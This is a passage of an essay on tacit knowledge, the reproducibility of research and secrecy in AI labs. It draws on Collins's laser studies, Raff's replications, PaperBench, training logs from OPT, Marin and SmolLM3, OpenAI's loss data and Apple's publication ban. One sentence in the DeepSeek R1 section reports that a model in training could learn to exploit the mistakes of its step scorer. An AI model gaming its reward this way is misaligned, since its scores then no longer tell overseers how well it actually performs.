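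Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins also twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes one reason that attempts to build a laser failed. The wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode had to be short. People who had visited a working laboratory copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and the laser failed.

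Even the experts did not always know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. A British team found the shapes impossible to make, while an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, with complete success.

Some of the gaps in the articles were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove success but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The failures therefore don't show how much of the method was impossible to write down. They also don't prove that personal contact was necessary, since a team that could telephone an expert had little reason to keep struggling with an article. Collins accepted that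 someone might reinvent the laser without any help. He also thought the case wasn't typical of science, because the field was new and the work was experimental.

### Sapphire and pork fat

In a later case, the experts taught the method in person. Designers of gravitational wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that keeps vibrating for a very long time after someone strikes it, a property physicists measure with the quality factor, or Q. A team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but for about 20 years nobody in the West measured more than about 50 million, according to Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*.

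Members of a team in Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. But the visits convinced the Glasgow team that the Russians were careful and honest, and the team kept trying through months of failure. When the physicist returned in June 1999, the team measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

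The Russians had published much of the technique. They even wrote in their book that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the supporting thread touched the crystal, but not how much fat to use. The Russian visitor greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow team found by trial and error whose skin worked best. The team also learned to wait longer before trusting a result. Several identical readings in a morning would once have satisfied them, but the visitor kept making tiny adjustments for days before he was convinced.

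Collins suggested that papers report how difficult an experiment was, including how many attempts it took to succeed the first time and how many it still takes. A reader who knows that the inventors needed 150 attempts is less likely to give up after ten. AI researchers could likewise report how many of their training runs failed.

In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian results, using tungsten wire. The visits may therefore have saved the Glasgow team time without being essential.

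### Objections to the idea of tacit knowledge

Collins counted several things as tacit knowledge: tricks that people hide, details they don't think to mention, skills they can only demonstrate, habits whose importance they haven't noticed, and abilities such as speaking a language, which nobody can fully explain. Some critics think such a broad idea explains little. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to the term and called for more precise definitions. Turner (1994) objected that a group has no plausible way to pass on a shared unspoken practice.

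Early work on lasers shows why results can be hard to rebuild from published papers. Builders who copied a working laser also copied its short wire, without knowing that the length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether the need for a short wire counts as knowledge at all, since nobody seems to have been aware of it.

The objection is fair, but copying still worked, which suggests that researchers can get round the problem by sharing the object as well as a description of it. This is much easier with software than with a laser. If AI papers fail to convey important details, releasing the code should help, even when the authors don't know which details matter.

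Secrets differ from tacit knowledge because their owners could write them down. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that the unclear boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge can be strategically useful. A company might say that a method is too subtle to describe when it prefers not to describe it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

### Rebuilding AI methods without the code

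*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the largest test of what AI papers convey. Raff alone tried to implement the methods in 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote all the code independently and excluded any paper whose released code he had seen before succeeding. He generally counted a replication as successful if it confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims, and he replicated 162 papers, or 63.5%.

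Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. Papers were reproduced more often if they specified their hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), contained more tables and had fewer equations per page. Empirical papers were reproduced more often than theoretical ones. Papers with very detailed pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language) were reproduced more often, but so were papers with none. Papers that gave only a terse list of steps were reproduced least often.

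The strongest predictor of whether Raff could replicate a paper was its readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read the paper before he had implemented the whole method. He replicated every paper that needed only one reading. This measure is partly circular, because a reader who cannot get a method working will naturally reread the paper.

Whether the authors had released their code made no significant difference to whether Raff could rebuild a paper's results. Raff did not use the code, so this means only that papers with released code were not noticeably clearer or vaguer than the rest.

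The finding most relevant to frontier labs is that Raff never replicated a paper that needed a computing cluster (a group of linked machines that work on one task), although he had access to one. He suggested that the available software was not good enough, or that such papers may leave out details of how the authors organised the cluster. Frontier labs train their models on very large clusters, so there are probably more details that a paper about that work could leave out.

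Raff chose many of the papers because he wanted their methods for his software library. Some described well-known algorithms that other people had already explained in lecture notes, which would raise the success rate. Someone with a different background might have succeeded with different papers.

### When authors answer questions

Raff wrote to the authors of 50 papers, and 26 replied. Success differed enormously between the two groups:

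| Contact with authors | Papers | Replicated | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors replied | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Authors did not reply | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Raff did not contact them | 205 | 139 | 68% |

Replies from authors don't fully explain the gap between 4% and 85%. Raff rebuilt 68% of the papers in the last row with no help from their authors. If help were all that mattered, he should have done about as well with the papers whose authors didn't reply. He often wrote to ask about unclear or missing details, so the 50 papers were probably harder than average to begin with.

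Authors who reply may also differ from those who don't. Those who still have good notes can answer easily and probably wrote more careful papers, and those who doubt their results have a reason not to reply. Raff added that getting a reply may have encouraged him to try harder.

A fair test would use papers on which the implementer was stuck. The implementer would write to the authors about a randomly chosen half, then compare the two halves, whether or not the authors replied. Until someone does this, the size of the effect is unknown. Some of it is probably real, because the gap is so large and because the laser builders also depended on people who had already succeeded.

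Secrecy can make even a published paper less useful if readers need to ask its author a question to rebuild the result. An author who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to answer.

### What shared code adds

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, set out to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI studies from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30 because they could not get the data or hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22, using the original code where they could find it, and did not contact the authors.

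| What the authors shared | Studies | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Replication succeeded at least partly for 6 of 7 studies with code and data (86%) and 5 of 15 with data alone (33%). A study could count as a partial success even if only one of its experiments gave a matching result.

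These percentages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97% for studies with code and from about 15% to 58% for those without. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Researchers who share code may also do more careful work.

The time limit probably widened the gap, since having the code saves time. The team used all 40 hours on 12 of the 22 studies without finishing every experiment. Raff set no limit, and once succeeded after working on a paper intermittently for four and a half years. That may be one reason he did so much better without code. The 33% better reflects what a small team can get out of a paper in a week than everything the paper contains.

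More than half of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously. Badly documented or incomplete code did not seem to matter, as long as people could read it. Two studies had released only compiled programs, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read, and the team replicated neither. This fits the case of the laser wire, because readable code includes choices that the authors never thought to explain.

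Sharing code did not solve problems with data. The team could not reproduce the results of any of the five studies whose published dataset didn't match the description in the paper, or of the four that didn't explain how the authors had divided the data between training and testing. Running someone else's code can also repeat their mistakes, so a matching result does not prove that the method works as the paper describes.

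Coakley and colleagues used the 86% and 33% rates to estimate how much AI research others could replicate. Because more papers now share code and data, their estimate rose from 28% of empirical papers in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The increase is plausible, but the figures are based on 22 old and unusually famous studies. If the ends of the two confidence intervals are used instead, the 2024 estimate ranges from about 35% to 78%.

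### AI agents as readers of papers

AI agents make it possible to repeat such tests far more often. In *PaperBench*, OpenAI researchers (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set agents to replicate 20 papers selected for special presentation at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Each agent had to write the code from scratch and could browse the internet, but could not use the original authors' code. The researchers then ran the agent's program on a fresh machine to check that its results were genuine.

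For each paper, the team spent several weeks writing a grading rubric with one of the authors. The rubrics break the 20 papers down into 8,316 requirements, each of which an agent either meets or fails. Some ask whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match. The requirements form a tree, and each branch takes the weighted average of the scores below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

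Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights of 2 and 1. An agent that scores 60% on the first and 0% on the second gets 40% overall. An agent can therefore earn a respectable score without replicating any of the paper's main results.

In April 2025 the best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%. Agents have since improved so much that these scores are mainly of historical interest. Even in April 2025, missing information was probably not the main obstacle. The agents' final programs ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of an allowed 12 hours, which suggests that many agents barely attempted the full experiments.

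By October 2026 agents could do much more of the work but still seldom finished it. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agent setups on 93 tasks from 12 areas of research. The best setup earned 59.08% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%). On 71 of the tasks, no setup achieved a full reproduction. Agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but were weakest at validating the results. The tasks cover many sciences, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from PaperBench.

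PaperBench is also not a pure test of what papers contain, because each agent started with a list of clarifications from the paper's authors that filled some of the gaps. Researchers could measure how much the clarifications help by running the same agent on the same paper many times, with and without them. This would avoid most of the problems with Raff's comparison.

### Reading or searching for missing details

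If a paper omits a detail such as the learning rate, an agent may guess a sensible value from the rest of the text and from similar work. It can also try several values and keep the one that comes closest to the published result.

Existing scores do not show how much each approach contributes. Wu and colleagues found that more interaction with the task did not necessarily improve performance, which is some evidence that trial and error alone is not enough. Searching also depends on recognising a correct result, and the agents did worst at validation. Newer models may also succeed by remembering the original code, which could be in their training data. Such an agent would look good at filling gaps but would be no help with a method that nobody had released.

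Researchers could distinguish these explanations by deleting details from new papers and varying how much computing power agents get. If deleting details lowered the success rate and more computing power restored it, the agents would be finding the details by search. If they did equally well with little computing power, they would be inferring the details from the text and prior knowledge.

The settings a company withholds from a published paper can be much harder to find if they interact. Suppose a paper omits five settings, each with four plausible values. If each setting affects the result separately, an agent can vary one at a time and needs at most 16 runs. If the settings interact, it may need to try all 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

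| Cost of one run | 16 runs | 1,024 runs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $160 | $10,240 |
| $1 million | $16 million | $1.02 billion |

Withholding training settings gives almost no protection when rivals can search for them with runs that cost $10 each. It can still give substantial protection when each run means training a large model, unless rivals can do most of the search on small models. The methods that make small models reliable predictors of large models' results, which OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report, may therefore be worth more to a rival than any single setting.

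A company protects a method better by withholding its central idea than by withholding the settings, because rivals who lack the idea don't know what to vary. But the company still reveals that the result is possible when it demonstrates a product or publishes benchmark scores. One physicist told Collins that getting a helium–neon laser to work took so much patience that nobody would persist without knowing it could be done, and added, "Once you know it will go you can do it." An AI agent can keep trying at little expense, but someone still has to decide whether the search is worth funding.

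Better agents could also reduce what a company loses by publishing. In the earlier invented example, the company lost 10 months of exclusive use, worth $20 million, by publishing immediately, and saved $10 million in pay. If agents halve the time rivals need, with or without the paper, the company loses only 5 months, worth $10 million, which equals the saving on pay.

Searching for missing settings will mostly benefit those who can afford many runs. A frontier lab can use agents and a large cluster to recover settings that a competitor left out, while a university group with the same agents may not be able to pay for the experiments. Withholding details may therefore become less effective at stopping rival labs, while still shutting out academics who were never much of a commercial threat.

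## Records that explain why design choices were made

A team that rebuilds an AI system from a paper may not know why the original team built it that way. If the new team has twice as much data or uses a different type of chip, some of the original choices will no longer be right, and the team has to run experiments to find out which.

### What papers leave out

Researchers usually omit failed attempts, although these can take up most of a project. They also rarely say which choices they made only because time or hardware ran short. Marin disclosed that it chose its model's size largely to fit the computers it had reserved. Without that explanation, a reader might have assumed the size was chosen on its technical merits and copied it.

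Papers also leave out the order in which decisions were made. Suppose a team finds that its model is unstable and adds a correction. The team later changes the training method, which also fixes the instability, but keeps the correction because nobody has time to test the model without it. The paper lists both changes, and readers cannot tell that the correction may no longer be needed.

Some design choices rest on intuitions from small training runs, which can mislead. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A team that tested it only at the smaller size might drop it. If the team's paper then reported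 that the design "did not help" without giving the size of the test run, it would mislead larger labs.

In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the biologist Peter Medawar argued that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, even when their facts are right. In the standard layout, the results come before the discussion, as if the researchers had gathered facts with no expectations and then worked out what they meant. Medawar thought scientists start with an expectation that guides what they look for, and he suggested putting the discussion first. In another passage, quoted in *Sir Peter Medawar on scientific method* (2010), he wrote that "nearly all scientific research leads nowhere", or leads somewhere other than where it was heading, and that people forget the errors afterwards.

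Papers have good reason not to record every false start, since a reader checking whether a result is true needs the evidence for it, and describing every failed attempt would get in the way. That reason is weaker when the reader wants to build something different, because the false starts show which changes are likely to fail.

### Explanations that nobody has tested

A paper can also give the wrong reason for a design choice. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that machine learning researchers often present speculation as explanation. Their main example is batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those signals as the network learns, but they never specified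 how to measure this shift. Later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong, but other researchers had already repeated it as fact.

An engineer can use batch normalization without knowing why it works. But an engineer who wants a substitute that needs less computation will probably try to keep the signals' distribution steady, and may waste months if that isn't why batch normalization works.

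Lipton and Steinhardt also criticised papers that introduce several changes at once without ablations, because a single change may account for the whole improvement. They cite Melis and colleagues, who re-examined a series of gains in language modelling that researchers had credited to new network designs. The gains came from better-tuned settings, and a design almost unchanged since 1997 did best once it was tuned equally well.

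Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples from their own papers and from researchers they admired, so the examples don't show how common these faults are. They also took seriously the argument that higher standards would slow the field. The 2012 paper that made neural networks the leading approach to image recognition combined several techniques, some of which later proved unnecessary, without ablations. The experiments took so much computation, and the results were so important, that waiting for ablations may not have been worthwhile.

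The same problem is worse for large language models. Testing five changes by removing one at a time takes six full training runs, including the run with all five, and testing every combination takes 32. A lab that can afford only one run at full size has to rely on smaller tests, so even its own staff may not know which changes helped.

### Logs from large training runs

In 2022 Meta published the logbook of the engineers who trained OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. They trained it on 992 GPUs (the chips used for most AI work) over about two months, and hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. When the loss, the model's prediction error, shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and resumed with a lower learning rate. They also tried a simpler method of updating the weights, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

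These repairs left irregular drops in OPT's learning rate. Someone who saw only the final curve might assume that Meta planned the drops and copy them. The logbook shows that the engineers were reacting to trouble. It doesn't show that each repair worked, because the engineers rarely had the time or hardware to check whether the model would have recovered without it.

Marin records its reasons more systematically. Its researchers open a public page for each experiment and attach the code and training curves. Before they have the results, they usually state on the page what they want to find out, which makes it harder to invent a neat reason afterwards.

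One decision from Marin's 32-billion-parameter model shows what such a record adds. The team began by scaling up the design of its smaller model. Well into the run, the loss began to spike, and the team worried that the spikes would do lasting damage. It considered several remedies that would leave the design alone, such as skipping the most extreme updates, rebuilding the stored information of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and switching to a different optimiser, but none solved the problem.

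The team then changed the model itself by adding QK-norm. A transformer calculates how much attention to give each earlier word by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key. If these numbers grow too large, the results become extreme and can destabilize training. QK-norm rescales both lists before the multiplication. The team kept the rest of the trained weights. The loss rose at first because the model had to adjust, but it then recovered, and the severe spikes stopped.

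A conventional paper might report only that the model used QK-norm. The log also records that the smaller model did not need it, that simpler fixes failed, and that a team can add it partway through a run. This evidence comes from a single run, however, and Marin did not train a second 32-billion-parameter model to see whether the spikes would have faded on their own.

### A restart after a trillion tokens

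*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains how Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models, trained its SmolLM family of small language models. It criticises published reports because they "only show what worked" and apply "rosy retrospection". The guide begins with whether to train a model at all, and advises readers to start from a proven design and test each change in a small ablation before adopting it.

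The guide's best-known story concerns SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. After training on a trillion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), the model was doing worse than the team expected. The loss curve had not shown the fault. According to the blog post *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, the team noticed it only because they were carefully comparing the model's progress with earlier results.

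The cause could have been the data, the design or the software. The team had already tested many of the new choices in small ablations, but not tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several GPUs. Their previous model was too small to need it. Each GPU holds a different part of the layer and should start from different random numbers. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the software had given every GPU the same random seed, so they all started from the same numbers.

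The team corrected the seed and started again rather than continue with a model that would probably stay below its potential. This meant giving up about a trillion tokens of training out of a planned 11 trillion. The correction is one line of code that adds each GPU's number to the seed.

Another team with the corrected code would avoid the bug without knowing the story. A team writing its own software would benefit more from the story, because it would learn that a model can have this fault while its loss looks normal, and that small tests on one GPU cannot reveal it. The story also shows why detailed results from old models are worth keeping, since comparison with them exposed the problem.

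### Reusing other teams' reasons and failures

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. In its report on OLMo 2, Ai2 also explains many of the changes it made after an earlier model trained unstably. One change concerned weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a model's weights towards zero. Ai2 found that weight decay was shrinking the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Very small embeddings can make the updates to the first layers too large, so Ai2 stopped applying weight decay to the embeddings.

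Hugging Face adopted this change for SmolLM3 and reported that the embeddings settled at a healthier size and that performance did not suffer. The team knew to check the embeddings, and not just the final score, because Ai2 had explained the problem as well as publishing the setting.

In *SmolLM3*, Hugging Face also reported a change that made no difference. The team increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 64,000, training on 50 billion tokens at each stage. They tested whether adding more books, code repositories and long web pages would help, and found no further improvement. Another team with a similar model can skip adding this material, or at least leave it until last.

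DeepSeek's first paper on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, has a section on two failed attempts. One used a second model to score each step of an answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether each one was right, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The other used a search method like the one that helped computers master the board game Go. Text offers far more possible next moves than a board game, and limiting the search tended to leave the model stuck with mediocre answers.

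DeepSeek added that its failures did not prove either method unworkable. This caveat was needed because the section gave few details about how large the experiments were or how long the team persisted. Other researchers could learn which difficulties to expect, but not whether ten times as much computing power would have overcome them. A brief report of failure can do harm if it persuades many teams to abandon a good idea.

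It is hard to measure how much these records help. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model*, a company blog post, reports that one researcher reproduced the main stages of training that follow pretraining (the initial stage, when a model learns to predict text) within weeks, using a recipe inspired mainly by SmolLM3. But Hugging Face had released SmolLM3's code, data and settings as well as the reasons for its design choices, and the result doesn't show which of these saved the most time.

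### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026 OpenAI published valuable results but almost nothing about the methods behind them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using such measurements to set shared safety limits and accepted that competitors would see more clearly from the data where OpenAI stood.

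The measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains as follows. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the correct token, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A lower L means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability a model gives the correct token is e^(−L), so lowering L from 0.91 to 0.76 raises that probability from about 40% to 47%.

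OpenAI tested 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the scores for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

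Outsiders could learn a good deal from this. Raschka took it as evidence that pretraining was still improving, though many people had supposed it had stopped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress over that time must have come from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example, in which GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

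A rival could learn from these findings where to look for improvements, but not how to make them. The findings also do not establish what caused the 2026 acceleration. A pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (2026), argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a burst of delayed progress could be mistaken for a permanent increase in speed. This explanation fits public reports, but so do others, and OpenAI's data are not enough to determine which is correct.

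| Possible cause of the faster fall | Data that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| More computing power | Loss plotted against the computation used in training |
| Better methods or training data | Old and new recipes trained with equal computation |
| Several years of improvements applied together | The date when each improvement was ready |
| A fault in the measurement | Loss on larger and more varied test sets |

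Raschka asked for the first of these. The measurement is a concern partly because OpenAI's test set was small and its models did not all split text into tokens in the same way. Mowshowitz thought a measurement fault could explain the change, but doubted that it did.

METR researchers have also tried to explain why broader measures of capability did not accelerate at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes their hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Without OpenAI's training records, they could present this explanation only as a possibility.

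Companies' models are also hard to compare by loss per token, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another divides it into 125 with an average loss of 0.64. The total loss is 80 for both, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second appears better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that it was not hard to adjust for this.

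OpenAI's disclosure prompted a competitor to share more. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that labs rarely share such data. Publishing results can therefore encourage other labs to publish theirs, even when they all keep their methods secret.

Outsiders can learn much more when recipes and data are public. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of open model recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Nobody outside OpenAI can combine its old and new methods in this way. But Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, far less than a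 frontier lab uses, so Davidson's warning about methods that work only at large scale applies to their estimate too.

### The cost of keeping such records

Recording the reasons for design choices takes time. Suppose a lab has 50 researchers who each cost $500,000 a year and spend 5% of their time on records, for a total of $1.25 million a year. If a wasted training run costs $1 million, the records save more than they cost if they prevent two such runs a year. A frontier lab could recover the cost by avoiding one failure, but a small university group with cheap experiments may never recover it.

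Publishing the records is riskier than keeping them, because rivals can learn from a list of failures which experiments to skip. Pachocki hesitated to publish even a series of scores. Records about data may also help people sue a company over how it obtained the data. A log full of crashes and guesses can embarrass the people who wrote it, which gives them a reason to write less or to tidy it up.

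Records written afterwards are easier to read but less reliable. Hugging Face published its guide in October 2025, after the team knew how SmolLM3 had turned out, so they could have fallen into the same rosy retrospection they criticised. Meta's engineers wrote their logbook during the run, before they knew the outcome, but much of it is shorthand for colleagues, which makes it harder for outsiders to follow. Marin states a question before each experiment and writes a summary at the end, which reduces both problems but requires writing up each experiment twice.

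There is little public evidence on whether frontier labs keep such records for their own staff. OpenAI's loss data go back to GPT-3.5, so the company evidently has comparable results for several generations of models, but results are much easier to store than reasons. The *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023), written mostly by Google researchers, offers some evidence that companies neglect to record reasons. It says that engineers working on commercial problems rarely have time to turn what they do into general advice.

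Closed labs have a strong motive to keep better records of why they made their design choices. When an experienced researcher leaves, a lab without records loses the reasons for that person's choices, and a competitor may gain them. But a written record is easier to copy than a colleague's memory, so a lab worried about leaks may limit who can read it. Under OpenAI's information tenting, for example, even a team's excellent notes might never reach another team with the same problem. AI agents may make record-keeping easier, since they can log every experiment they run, but a log of actions doesn't include a person's reasons for choosing one result over another. If nobody wrote the reasons down, a lab that later decided to publish everything would have to reconstruct them from memory.

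## Two completed cases: Apple's publication ban and MIRI's nondisclosure policy

Two organisations adopted secrecy early enough that some of the results are now visible. For commercial reasons, Apple barred its AI researchers from publishing until December 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe, decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private, partly because it feared helping others to build dangerous AI. In 2020 its leaders concluded that their main private project had largely failed.

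### Apple before December 2016

Much of the public account of Apple's rules comes from one article, *Apple’s Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015), which Jack Clark wrote for Bloomberg. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s extreme secrecy retarding its artificial intelligence work* (2015) quotes Clark's description of a large AI conference in Montreal in 2014, where employees of Google, Microsoft and IBM presented papers and Apple's researchers attended but presented none. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*, Apple's researchers did not say who employed them unless asked, and Apple had not produced any AI papers when Clark's article appeared.

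Apple also told its AI staff to lock their offices whenever they left, and kept teams unaware of similar work elsewhere in the company. A machine learning professor in Ontario said new recruits could not announce their jobs on LinkedIn or Twitter, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy*.

These reports all repeat Clark's, but a former Apple engineer independently described similar rules to BuzzFeed News (2017). Only five people in a team of ten might know about a project, so colleagues working side by side could each have information the other lacked. The engineer said this caused bad feeling because people could not see the purpose of their work. OpenAI's information tenting is a recent version of the same practice.

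Professors told Clark that the rules put off good candidates. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal said the strongest researchers did not want to work somewhere closed. Trevor Darrell, who ran a machine learning centre at Berkeley, said top students cared most about being able to keep publishing. Professors have their own reasons to favour openness, but the pay studies also found that many scientists put a monetary value on the right to publish.

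Potential recruits gave more direct evidence. Yuhuai Wu, a machine learning student in Toronto whom Apple had tried to recruit, worried that joining the company would mean becoming invisible to other researchers. Shreshth Gandhi, a scientist at the biotech company Deep Genomics, said that Apple had refused to give a friend even a vague idea of the job on offer. Both spoke to BuzzFeed News in 2017, after the publication ban had ended, so Apple's reputation for secrecy had outlasted the ban.

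### What Apple published after the ban

Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined Apple as director of AI research in October 2016, announced the change at the same annual conference that December. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) suggested that Apple mainly wanted to attract talent. *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* (Reisinger, 2016) also linked the decision to trouble hiring and years of criticism from scientists. Both explanations came from reporters, not from Apple. The timing fits, since a professor with a public career may well have asked for the right to publish before accepting the job.

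The first paper came out within weeks of the announcement. It described a way to train image-recognition systems on computer-generated pictures, and it won a best paper award at a leading computer vision conference in 2017. Apple had submitted it three weeks before the announcement, so at least one team had already produced work of a high academic standard.

Few papers followed. Late in 2017 BuzzFeed News could find only four papers by Apple researchers on arXiv, and Apple pointed to three more at a speech conference. In 2016 alone, Google published 203 AI papers and Facebook posted 125 articles on arXiv, according to their spokespeople. The companies may have counted papers differently, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

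In July 2017 Apple also started a website, the *Apple Machine Learning Journal*. Its first post was a rewritten version of the prize-winning paper without the researchers' names (Vanian, 2017, *Apple Just Got More Public About Its Artificial Intelligence Plans*). Five months later the site had seven posts, which named teams instead of individuals. An AI professor who asked for anonymity told BuzzFeed News that it was impossible to learn anything from the post on handwriting recognition, but thought a later one on face detection was better.

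### Did secrecy hold Apple back?

Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called Apple "completely out of the loop". Yet Apple's researchers could read everyone else's papers and attend conferences. If secrecy slowed them down, it probably did so by deterring recruits, preventing outsiders from commenting on their work, or letting Apple's teams repeat one another's mistakes. Apple Maps, which critics cited as a product that suffered from this isolation, is a weak example because Google had started on its maps years earlier and Apple was in a hurry to replace them.

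Apple's privacy rules are another possible explanation. The company kept most user data on the phone and deleted it after a few months, while Google and Amazon kept it on their own servers until users asked them to remove it. Chris Nicholson, head of the AI company Skymind, said this gave Apple's rivals an advantage because more data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Phones also have less memory and power than data centres. Apple replied that having the right data mattered more than having the most.

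Poor management could have had the same effect. Former members of the team behind Siri, Apple's voice assistant, told the Wall Street Journal that unambitious goals, changes in strategy and the company's focus on the iPhone had slowed their progress.

If Apple's main problem was a lack of user data, it should have done worst with products that learn from millions of people's requests, such as Siri, and better where it could collect or generate its own training data. If the main problem was secrecy, most of its AI should have suffered. Hannes Bretschneider, a co-founder of Deep Genomics, told BuzzFeed News that Siri had long trailed Google's and Amazon's assistants, but that no company was better placed than Apple to build features like the iPhone X's face recognition. This fits the data explanation better than the secrecy one, although it is one person's view of two products, and bad management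 of Siri would produce the same pattern.

Secrecy and privacy may also have worsened each other's drawbacks. A company with little user data especially needs methods that work without it. Apple's first paper described one such method, training on artificial images. Another is differential privacy, which lets a company learn about its users as a group without revealing anything about an individual. Academics were working on such problems too, so a company that avoided academics lost contact with people who could help it work within its own privacy rules.

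### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep its results inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. In its new research, MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. It hoped to build AI that people could understand and direct from the start.

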